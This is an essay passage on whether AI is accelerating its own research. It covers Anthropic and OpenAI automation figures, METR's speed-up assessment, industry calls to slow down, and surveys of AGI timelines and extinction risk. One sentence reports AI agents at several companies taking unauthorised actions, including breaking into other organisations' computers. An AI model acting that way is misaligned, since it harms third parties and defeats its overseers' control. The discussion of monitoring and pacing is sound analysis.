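Claude is better at running experiments than at deciding which ones are worth running. One test of that second skill used 129 moments in real research sessions when an Anthropic researcher had taken a wrong turn. Several Claude models saw the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The model's idea was judged better 51 per cent of the time for Opus 4.5 and 64 per cent for Mythos Preview, which was released five months later.

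The comparison favoured the models because Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher was wrong. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. If one decision in ten is wrong and the rest are strong, Mythos Preview would improve on the researcher's choice about 24 per cent of the time. A laboratory that let the model make every decision would therefore usually do worse, although a researcher could still benefit from reading its suggestions.

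Anthropic also asked a group of Claude agents to work out how a weaker model could supervise the training of a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The test measured how far they could close the gap between the strong model's score when it learns from the weak supervisor and its score when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97 per cent. If the two scores were 60 and 80, the humans would have raised the lower score to about 65 and the agents to above 79. The agents designed every experiment themselves, and their work took 800 combined hours and cost about $18,000.

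However, people had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The experiment is good evidence that agents can invent methods when someone gives them a clear target and a quick way to measure success, but much research has neither.

The September index covers a wider range of work. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of the work "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while a person supervises. The Greek article *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*, from Reporter.gr, reports that a version of Claude rated the work using an outside company's scoring system and that people checked the results. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering and found no case of Claude working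 fully autonomously.

The 26 per cent figure is not a useful measure of how automated research is. Suppose the tasks Claude leads used to take 26 per cent of researchers' time and now take none. The other 74 per cent would take as long as before, so research would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Time spent supervising Claude would reduce that gain, and Claude's help with tasks it does not lead would increase it.

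### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's Sam Altman announced in October 2025 that the company would have an automated research intern by September 2026. On 6 September, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met that goal. It defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set the target, wrote the definition and judged the result itself. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

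By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The figure includes time when an agent runs without making progress, so it is a poor measure of output. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly treats it as a measure of how much work OpenAI delegates to agents, rather than of how many researchers they could replace.

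OpenAI's other data show that the intern still depends on people. Somebody had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents produced. Researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since January 2025, but they also had far more computing power, so the agents can't account for all of the increase.

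One of the more persuasive signs is that OpenAI's researchers ask one another for help less often. One of their main channels for technical support got fewer messages, and one team stopped holding office hours for colleagues with broken experiments. The researchers do not seem to have taken their questions to other human-run channels, so they were probably getting answers from agents.

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. But in OpenAI's own analysis of its researchers' requests, success rates generally rose from January to July. Both findings could be right, because a model can get better at the requests people choose to give it without getting better at a fixed set of research problems.

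Willison joked that recursive self-improvement was OpenAI's "new AGI", and like AGI, the term has come to mean different things. Some companies use it for any contribution AI makes to improving AI, while others use it only for AI that does all of that work. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Los Angeles Times that in the looser sense it had been going on for years, since developers already used each generation of models to write code for the next.

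### Why faster coding may not mean faster research

The bottlenecks that Frey described in drug development also exist inside AI companies. Favaro and Clark call the problem Amdahl's law, after a rule from computing. Anthropic had already run into it when its engineers could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

Wiblin thinks even instant, unlimited code might not double the speed of research. He expects computing power to be the tightest limit. A company with a million automated researchers would still have a limited number of chips for their experiments, and most of the researchers would be waiting to use them.

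He also describes a conversation with an AI researcher who said that some tasks that took him a year during his doctorate a decade ago would now take an afternoon. Shared software had made those tasks a few hundred times faster, yet the field had advanced at a roughly constant rate. This is only an anecdote, but it is relevant to the premise about returns that Good left out. Wiblin accepts that shared software differs from a machine that can replace the researcher.

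In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, an experiment from July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for two papers, but the original researchers rejected both. Repeating one case with an OpenAI model produced a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else tackles their question. Still, the agents failed at the part of research beyond engineering, which Anthropic and OpenAI also describe as mostly human.

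Favaro and Clark answer that AI rarely advances through great ideas. Most progress, they say, comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, they argue, each person can direct far more work than before. That is a good reason to expect faster progress, but people would still have to choose the problems, and that step would then limit the pace.

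METR, the non-profit that had tested GPT-5, criticised Anthropic in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) for relying on staff surveys, since people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. METR also thought the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could do all the research itself.

### Has the pace doubled?

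Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, it plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In August 2026 it reported that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2".

Anthropic's later estimates moved closer to the threshold. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the company estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and at about 1.7 times in the documentation for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5.

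By then Anthropic had let METR in to check. A small team spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times.

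Much of the public evidence comes from an index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, and these made it much harder to defend Wiblin's July argument that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump. He had based that argument on the model's successor, which seemed to return to the old trend.

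METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the change. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. If Anthropic's pace rose to 1.9 times its old level and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, then without AI the company would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR heard that Claude mainly assisted researchers and did not yet make major contributions alone.

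The philosopher Toby Ord objected that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-time jump in ability. Suppose the index used to rise by 1 point a month and rose by 22.8 points in the past year, or 1.9 a month. If the larger run supplied 6 of those points at once, the remaining 16.8 come to 1.4 a month. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Ord's correction brings the real speed-up to about 1.4 times. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR had relied mainly on other evidence, and that the test scores looked central only because Anthropic had let METR publish them.

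*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists further reasons for caution. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic may therefore have been catching up with its rivals for part of the year. Most of the test tasks also have clear answers, and AI improves fastest at such tasks. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model now said it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

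The main difficulty is that Anthropic removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. His reason is plausible, since a company that has found a way to speed up research would not want to publish it. But readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important point, which is how much of the speed-up AI caused.

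An intelligence explosion requires progress to keep accelerating, so even a true doubling of the pace would not be one if the pace then stayed level. Rodriguez, for example, imagines two years of progress taking six months, then three months, then six weeks. METR thought continued acceleration was possible and found nothing likely to stop it in the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times.

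Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said, in its filing for a stock-market listing, that it has crossed its own threshold. The company based this on its current pace and what it expects from its next models, and was still evaluating the implications. By 24 November, Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) had brought METR's finding to a general audience. In it, Rachel Steratore of RAND urged people to prepare.

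### What counts as a machine inventing?

So far, AI has mostly sped up inventions that people were already working on. The last-invention claim requires AI to do more than that, and several cases from 2026 show how hard it is to tell when it has.

In May, OpenAI announced that an unreleased language model had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, the problem of how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. According to Wiblin, the model had no mathematical software. It laid out possible ways to disprove the conjecture, worked through them one by one, and kept going with the last until it succeeded. Most mathematicians believed the conjecture, so few had tried to disprove it. The proof also needed a technique from a distant branch of mathematics that few specialists in the problem would have known.

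The model supplied the crucial step in the proof, and mathematicians could check it. A sceptic could call the proof a recombination, because all the ingredients were already somewhere in the mathematical literature. But human inventors also mostly combine what others have found, and few people would deny a mathematician credit for that reason.

Credit is much less clear in biology. On 23 September Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, according to Reuters. *The New York Times*, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the group's account is right, the discovery may be poor evidence that a machine invented anything, even if Anthropic described the enzymes accurately. Deciding how much credit Claude deserves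 would require a record of what the group told it and what it added, whereas the unit distance proof can be judged by reading it.

OpenAI's mathematics made the problem of checking much larger. On 6 October, it published 722 manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). They were written by the unreleased model behind its September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Many come with proofs in Lean, a program that checks every step. If Lean accepts a proof, mathematicians need only confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Mathematicians must check the other manuscripts themselves, and OpenAI warned that these could contain errors.

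Rodriguez writes that AI is now solving Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute awards a prize only after a solution has been published for at least two years and mathematicians have accepted it, so no claim from 2026 can have qualified yet.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check many of the answers, just as it can score a game of Go. Results in mathematics are therefore a poor guide to how AI will do in medicine or engineering, but a better guide to how it will do in AI research, where some experiments also give a quick score. In most of these cases, people chose the problem. This is only a weak objection to the last-invention claim, since a patient who asks for a cure has not invented it. But a researcher who turns "make AI better" into a question worth testing has done part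 of the inventing, and there is still little evidence that machines can do this.

### The calls to slow down

Favaro and Clark ended their June article by writing that the world should have the option to slow or pause development of the most capable AI, and that Anthropic expected to do so if its closest rivals did the same and everyone could verify it. They argued that a company that stopped alone would only change who was in the lead. Fortune described their position as urging an industry-wide pause, which leaves out the condition.

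The condition is demanding because several companies in several countries would have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. They would also have to detect cheating, and a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Relations between governments and companies made agreement even harder. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic that same month to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. A government that restricts access to models this tightly is unlikely to let foreign inspectors examine how the company trains them.

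*Pacing the frontier*, a statement signed by more than 1,350 employees of the leading AI companies, called for an international effort to build the technical and political tools for managing the speed of AI development. Unlike the 2023 pause letter, which had demanded an immediate stop with a vague threshold, it left open when to use those tools, so people who disagreed about timelines could sign it. Control of AI also became a much less theoretical concern during the year, because AI agents at several companies took actions that nobody had authorised, including breaking into other organisations' computers.

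In September, company leaders joined the calls to slow down. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to make safety rules mandatory. OpenAI announced its research intern the same week. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which it could do without anyone else's agreement, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

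Hinton, Bengio and other researchers followed with a paper on 28 September. According to the Brazilian magazine *Exame*, they mentioned tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. They worried that the pace could become uncontrollable. Good had a similar concern in 1965, but he had no way to measure how close machines were to designing their successors.

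The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI as supporters of Amodei's call, and names Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, and President Trump among those who rejected a slowdown. Huang has a financial interest in opposing a slowdown because it would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips, but that doesn't make him wrong. Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported. If China kept going, a pause by American companies alone could give it the lead. Favaro and Clark made a similar point about a pause by one company.

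Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's decision to delay a model over safety concerns. Delaying a release protects the public from that model but does not necessarily slow research. The strongest models that METR examined at Anthropic were unreleased, and the company's staff were already using one of them to help build the next model.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The accord resembles Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators but does not address the pace of development, so Huang and Amodei's company could both sign it.

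METR estimated that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as a year earlier. At the same time, its chief executive was calling for restraint. One would expect this from Vinge's argument about competition, since no company thinks it will gain by slowing down first.

A partial slowdown can also leave total computing use almost unchanged, as happened at OpenAI. On 7 August, the company restricted work on its most advanced model, Astra, after early signs that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power that researchers used for training experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. They moved about 85 per cent of the freed computing power to other models, where use rose by 17.2 per cent. On those figures, the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

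## What AI researchers and forecasters expected, 2012 to 2026

Most of the people who called for a slowdown in 2026 ran AI companies, worked for them or were already famous. Other AI researchers had long avoided forecasts about AGI, partly because of the "AI winters", periods when funding and interest fell after researchers had promised too much. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic AI researcher recalls that less than ten years earlier a stranger opened a conversation by asking when the intelligence explosion would happen. Academics at the time preferred to talk about results they already had. By late 2026 the researcher found it very hard to name a task that AI researchers were sure AI would not soon be able to do.

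One academic's impression of colleagues is weak evidence of what a whole field expects. Since 2012, several teams have asked hundreds or thousands of researchers when they expect artificial general intelligence.

### Six surveys

In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) report a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. They defined HLMI as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is an easier standard than "every task". Just under a third of the people they contacted replied. The median answers were a 10 per cent chance of HLMI by 2022, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the hundred most-cited AI authors. The sample also included AGI specialists, who may have chosen that field because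 they expected early success.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, avoided this problem by writing to everyone it could reach who had recently published at leading machine-learning conferences. Katja Grace has led four of these surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the next two. AI Impacts ran the fourth in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, gives its results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Another team ran a similar survey in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

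In the AI Impacts surveys, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and report the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 10, 50 and 90 per cent, the group's date is 2047, even though one of them thinks HLMI by then is very unlikely and another thinks it very likely.

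| Forecast | Year made | Respondents (response rate) | Date for a 50 per cent chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, IBM lecture | 1958 | – | About 1978 | 20 |
| Good, essay | 1962 | – | 1978 | 16 |
| Good, chapter | 1965 | – | By 2000, "more probable than not" | Up to 35 |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 (31%) | 2040 | 27 or 28 |
| AI Impacts | 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 45 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | 2019 | 524 (20%) | 2060 | 41 |
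| AI Impacts | 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 38 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 24 |
| AI Impacts | 2024 | 1,580 after exclusions (10%) | 2042 | 18 |

(Good was guessing about an ultraintelligent machine. The 2019 date comes from the researchers whom that team was contacting for the first time.)

The 2016 survey asked different people about a more capable machine than the first survey did, so the gap between 2040 in the first survey and 2061 in 2016 does not show that researchers grew more doubtful after AlexNet and AlphaGo. The four AI Impacts surveys are much easier to compare with one another.

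Their forecast date moved 19 years earlier, from 2061 to 2042. Portfolio makes the change sound larger by writing that the wait shrank from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that 27-year drop would have happened even if nobody had changed their mind, because eight years had passed between the two forecasts.

Researchers revised their forecast date by 19 years in total, 13 of them between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. In the six years before that, the date had moved by only one year. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but the new venues do not explain the change, because respondents from the original two gave very similar answers to the full group.

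Expectations about particular tasks moved much less. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 tasks in both years, such as folding laundry and assembling LEGO from instructions. On average, respondents moved their dates for these tasks one year earlier, though they moved 11 of the 32 later. For 15 of the 18 tasks that all three surveys covered, respondents gave later dates in 2023 than in 2016. If researchers in 2023 had expected everything to take a third less time, a task six years away would have moved two years earlier, and HLMI about 13. So part of the HLMI revision may reflect a change of mood about AGI rather than new knowledge about what AI could do next.

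Researchers answered the fourth survey a year before the coding agents of late 2025, so it can't show how they reacted to them. It probably also underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws respondents from.

### Is AGI always twenty years away?

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute tested the joke, often made by sceptics, that human-level AI has been twenty years away since the 1950s. Of 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Over a third of these put it 15 to 25 years ahead. That was the most common answer, though most of the predictions fell outside that range.

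Armstrong and Sotala also found that experts' predictions resembled those of non-experts, and that failed predictions resembled those whose dates had not yet come. A forecast of "about twenty years" is therefore weak evidence by itself, even from an expert. But their collection only includes predictions from people who chose to publish a date, and someone who thinks AGI is two centuries away has little reason to write about it. Surveys partly correct for this by asking people who would not have volunteered a forecast.

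In the AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date for AGI barely changed for six years and then moved earlier, and the wait fell from 45 years to 18. If AGI were always twenty years away, as the joke has it, the date would have slipped by a year every year. A sceptic could reply that researchers have only now begun to give the traditional forecast, since 24 and 18 years both fall inside Armstrong and Sotala's range. If researchers surveyed in 2030 say 2048, which would again be 18 years away, the sceptic will be right about them, but not if they still say 2042 or name an earlier year.

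Some shorter-term forecasts can already be checked. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture within three years, so their forecasts for mathematics were far too late. In 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* found that researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2034, compared with 2059 in its figures for the 2016 survey. The 2019 group gave almost the same date for HLMI as the 2016 group, which suggests that people can change their forecast for a milestone by decades without rethinking when HLMI will arrive.

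The 10 per cent forecasts are much harder to score. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave HLMI a one-in-ten chance by 2022, and the 2016 group gave it the same chance within nine years. Those dates passed without HLMI, but that doesn't show either group was wrong, because an event with a 10 per cent chance usually doesn't happen.

### Every task or every job

Quoting a single date from the 2023 survey can mislead, because the forecasts depended heavily on whether the question was about tasks or occupations. AI Impacts randomly assigned some respondents a question about HLMI, which concerns tasks, and others a question about when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The 1,714 people who answered about tasks gave 2047, while the 774 who answered about occupations gave 2116.

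Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do all or nearly all jobs. The survey randomly assigned each respondent one of the two questions, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. Because two large random groups should hold much the same views, the 69-year gap must come mostly from the questions or their context.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the two questions got different answers, but they describe two differences between them. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without a major disruption. Before answering the jobs question, people had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. Someone who has just thought about the hardest jobs to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs than someone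 asked about "every task" in general.

Forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. AI Impacts asked half the respondents how many years it would take for HLMI to reach a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance. It asked the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group gave a 50 per cent chance within 17 years, and the second within 34. This gap is larger than the 13-year shift between surveys. The shift is still real, because AI Impacts combined both forms of the question in each survey, and even the second group's 34 years was shorter than the combined figure from 2022.

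As a possible remedy, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the answers to the task and occupation questions and showing the middle half of individual opinions next to the average. This gives readers a better idea of the disagreement, although a pooled date between 2047 and 2116 may not be what either group of respondents had in mind.

The occupation date has moved less smoothly than the task date, from 2136 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in 2022, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. Both dates have moved earlier since 2022, which is stronger evidence that expectations changed than a shift in only one would be. Of the four named occupations, AI researcher matters most to the last-invention claim, and it was the only one that respondents in 2023 expected machines to take over sooner than respondents in 2016 had.

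### What researchers thought would follow

AI Impacts also asked respondents how likely Good's argument was to be broadly correct. Respondents read that if AI did nearly all research and development, improvements in AI would speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and that this loop could make progress more than ten times faster in under five years.

| Question | 2016 median | 2022 and 2023 median |
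|---|---|---|
| The argument is broadly correct | About even (41–60%) | About even (41–60%) |
| Technology advances dramatically faster within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% |
| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than people at every profession within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% |

Between 2016 and 2023, researchers moved their forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 14 years earlier but hardly changed their view of what it would lead to. The arrival of chatbots seems to have led them to expect HLMI sooner without making Good's argument more convincing to them.

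An even chance is a great deal of support for an argument that many researchers had dismissed at the Asilomar meeting. However, the question was about what *could* happen once AI does nearly all research, so a respondent could agree and still think that point is a century away. The median respondent also did not expect an explosion within two years of HLMI. An 80 per cent chance of much faster progress over 30 years fits a slow version of Good's loop at least as well as a fast one.

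### The answers on extinction

In 2016, 2022 and 2023 the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The average fell from 14 per cent in 2022 to 9 per cent in 2023, just after the open letters, so by this measure the letters had not made researchers as a group more afraid.

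The surveys also included questions about the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer to the most general version rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2024. Many respondents choose either 5 or 10 per cent, so the median can double when the share answering at least 10 per cent rises by a few percentage points to just over half. That share was 47 per cent in 2023 and, across all versions of the question, 51 per cent in 2024.

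A median also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. The commentator Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the respondents to a survey from December 2024 gave 1 per cent or less and another quarter gave 25 per cent or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. This disagreement is a good reason not to rely on the median of 10 per cent. It doesn't justify dismissing the danger, since a passenger whose pilots put the chance of a crash at 1, 10 and 25 per cent would still want to get off the plane.

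Not all researchers who see a serious risk want progress to slow. When researchers were asked in 2024 what pace of progress would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose faster, 34 per cent slower and 29 per cent the current speed. The share choosing slower was little changed from 35 per cent a year earlier, although the share who wanted *much* slower progress rose from 5 to 9 per cent.

The most common objection to these figures is that the people who did not reply may hold different views. One reader of AI Impacts' announcement suspected that researchers who give little weight to AI risk had ignored the 2023 survey. In 2024 the response rate was 10 per cent, so the 51 per cent of respondents who gave at least a one-in-ten chance were only about 5 per cent of everyone invited, and nobody can be certain what the people who did not reply think.

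Katja Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that her team paid people to take part, and that 95 per cent of those who began the 2023 survey finished it. Respondents who said they had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. She found some bias in the other direction, since researchers with a first degree from Asia were less likely to reply, and those who did reply expected HLMI sooner and gave higher risks.

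Grace is defending her own survey, but the answers from people with little prior interest in the subject are strong evidence that campaigners did not produce the result. They are weaker evidence about researchers who think the subject is foolish and deleted the email. A small informal poll suggested that about a tenth of those who did not reply might have refused because of their opinions, though Grace doubts the share is that high.

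Forecasts also depend on who is asked. In a 2022 study reported by Grace and colleagues, several groups estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. That record comes mostly from questions that resolve within a few years, so it may not carry over to forecasts for 2100. AI researchers have no tested record on such long-range questions either.

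### What the forecasters say

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run a monthly survey of a fixed panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). It also surveys superforecasters. The experts expect much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, but they disagree with one another. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of them gave AI about an 81 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30 per cent.

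The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert expected AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

These are conditional dates. Panel members first gave an 80 per cent chance that most of them would agree, at some point before 2100, that AGI existed, and the dates assume that this happens. If there is an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100 and, in that case, an even chance of it by 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. An ordinary 50 per cent date from the same people would therefore fall after 2050. (This is approximate, because the medians of two separate questions do not multiply exactly.)

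The answer also depends on what the panel will say, and a cautious panel could take years to agree that AGI had arrived. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute reworded one of its earlier results because the question had asked what panelists would say rather than how likely the event was.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit them, put AGI much earlier. The median went from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues. By July 2026, the site listed October 2032 for the "first general AI system". If the earlier figures are for the same question, the forecast had moved slightly later during a year of rapid progress. The site also listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI", which has to pass an easier set of tests.

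The earliest dates for AGI come from a poll of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 per cent thought AGI already existed, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years and 19.4 per cent in three to five years. The sample is small, and the definition of AGI requires only the ability to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. More than half the respondents also thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. Together, the answers show that at least 18 per cent believed both that AGI needed a breakthrough and that it already existed or was at most five years away.

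| Group | When they answered | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernews respondents | October 2026 | AI that matches a trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | 2029 to 2031 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | The "first general AI system" | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI that beats nine in ten professionals at all mainly non-physical work | 2047, if most of the panel agrees before 2100 |
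| Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, on the same condition |

Definitions explain only part of this range. HLMI includes physical work such as fixing roofs and cutting hair as well as office work, so it should arrive no earlier than AGI as the institute defines it, which excludes most physical jobs. Yet the AI Impacts respondents' date for HLMI was eight years earlier than the panel experts' date for AGI, even though the respondents had not seen the progress of 2025. Part of the reason may be that they took "better than human workers" to mean better than an average worker, which is easier than beating nine in ten professionals. The rest of the difference probably comes from who answered. People who publish machine-learning research may expect more of it than economists do, and people who forecast AGI on a website in their spare time are likely to find the subject exciting.

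In 2026 the institute wrote that recent test results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This is evidence against the later dates, but it does not show that the early ones are right, because AI systems could exceed expectations on tests whether AGI arrives in 2032 or in 2045.

Formal models have not narrowed the range. Grace and colleagues list several methods that calculate a date from assumptions about computing power, brains or past inventions, with medians from 2052 to after the year 3000. A model's assumptions are easier to criticise than a hunch, but someone still has to guess its inputs.

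### Grading *AI 2027*

In July 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for a superhuman programmer to a later date, but its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, moved the group's dates earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that could fully replace a company's programmers went from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's measurements led him to think that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half.

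A forecaster who only ever moved his date in one direction would be more suspicious than one who changes direction this often. If he could tell in advance that next quarter's evidence would make his date earlier, he should already have changed it.

In early 2026 the project also assessed the scenario's predictions for 2025. It reported that progress on the measurable ones was roughly 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario, while most of the qualitative ones were on schedule. At that pace, the superhuman programmer would arrive in early 2028 instead of March 2027, about 35 months after publication rather than 23. Superintelligence would arrive in the spring of 2029 instead of December 2027. This was the project's assessment of its own work, though the result counted against the scenario's dates.

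The scenario can also be checked against METR's estimates from its visit to Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. In the scenario, with computing power growing at its normal rate, AI speeds up overall progress by a factor of about 1.25 in early 2026 and 2 in January 2027. METR's central estimates were that Anthropic was progressing at 1.9 times its old pace and would have progressed at about 1.2 times that pace without AI, so AI was speeding up its progress by a factor of about 1.6. That is between the scenario's two values and roughly what it implies for a leading company in the autumn of 2026. But METR's range for the total speed-up is so wide that Anthropic could be well behind the fictional OpenBrain or already ahead of it.

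## What opinion polls show about the public

AI researchers shortened their timelines most between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. Americans became much more uneasy about AI over roughly the same period, but that does not show they expected more of it. Pollsters usually ask people how they feel about AI and seldom ask when machines will surpass humans. According to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?*, long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare because most surveys cover a single point in time. The best evidence comes from a few questions that pollsters have repeated with the same wording, nearly all in the United States.

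### Fear for the human race

Monmouth University has twice asked Americans how worried they are that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". In spring 2015, 44 per cent of 1,005 adults said they were very or somewhat worried. In late January 2023, 55 per cent of 805 adults said so (Monmouth University Poll, 2023). The share who were very worried rose from 16 to 25 per cent.

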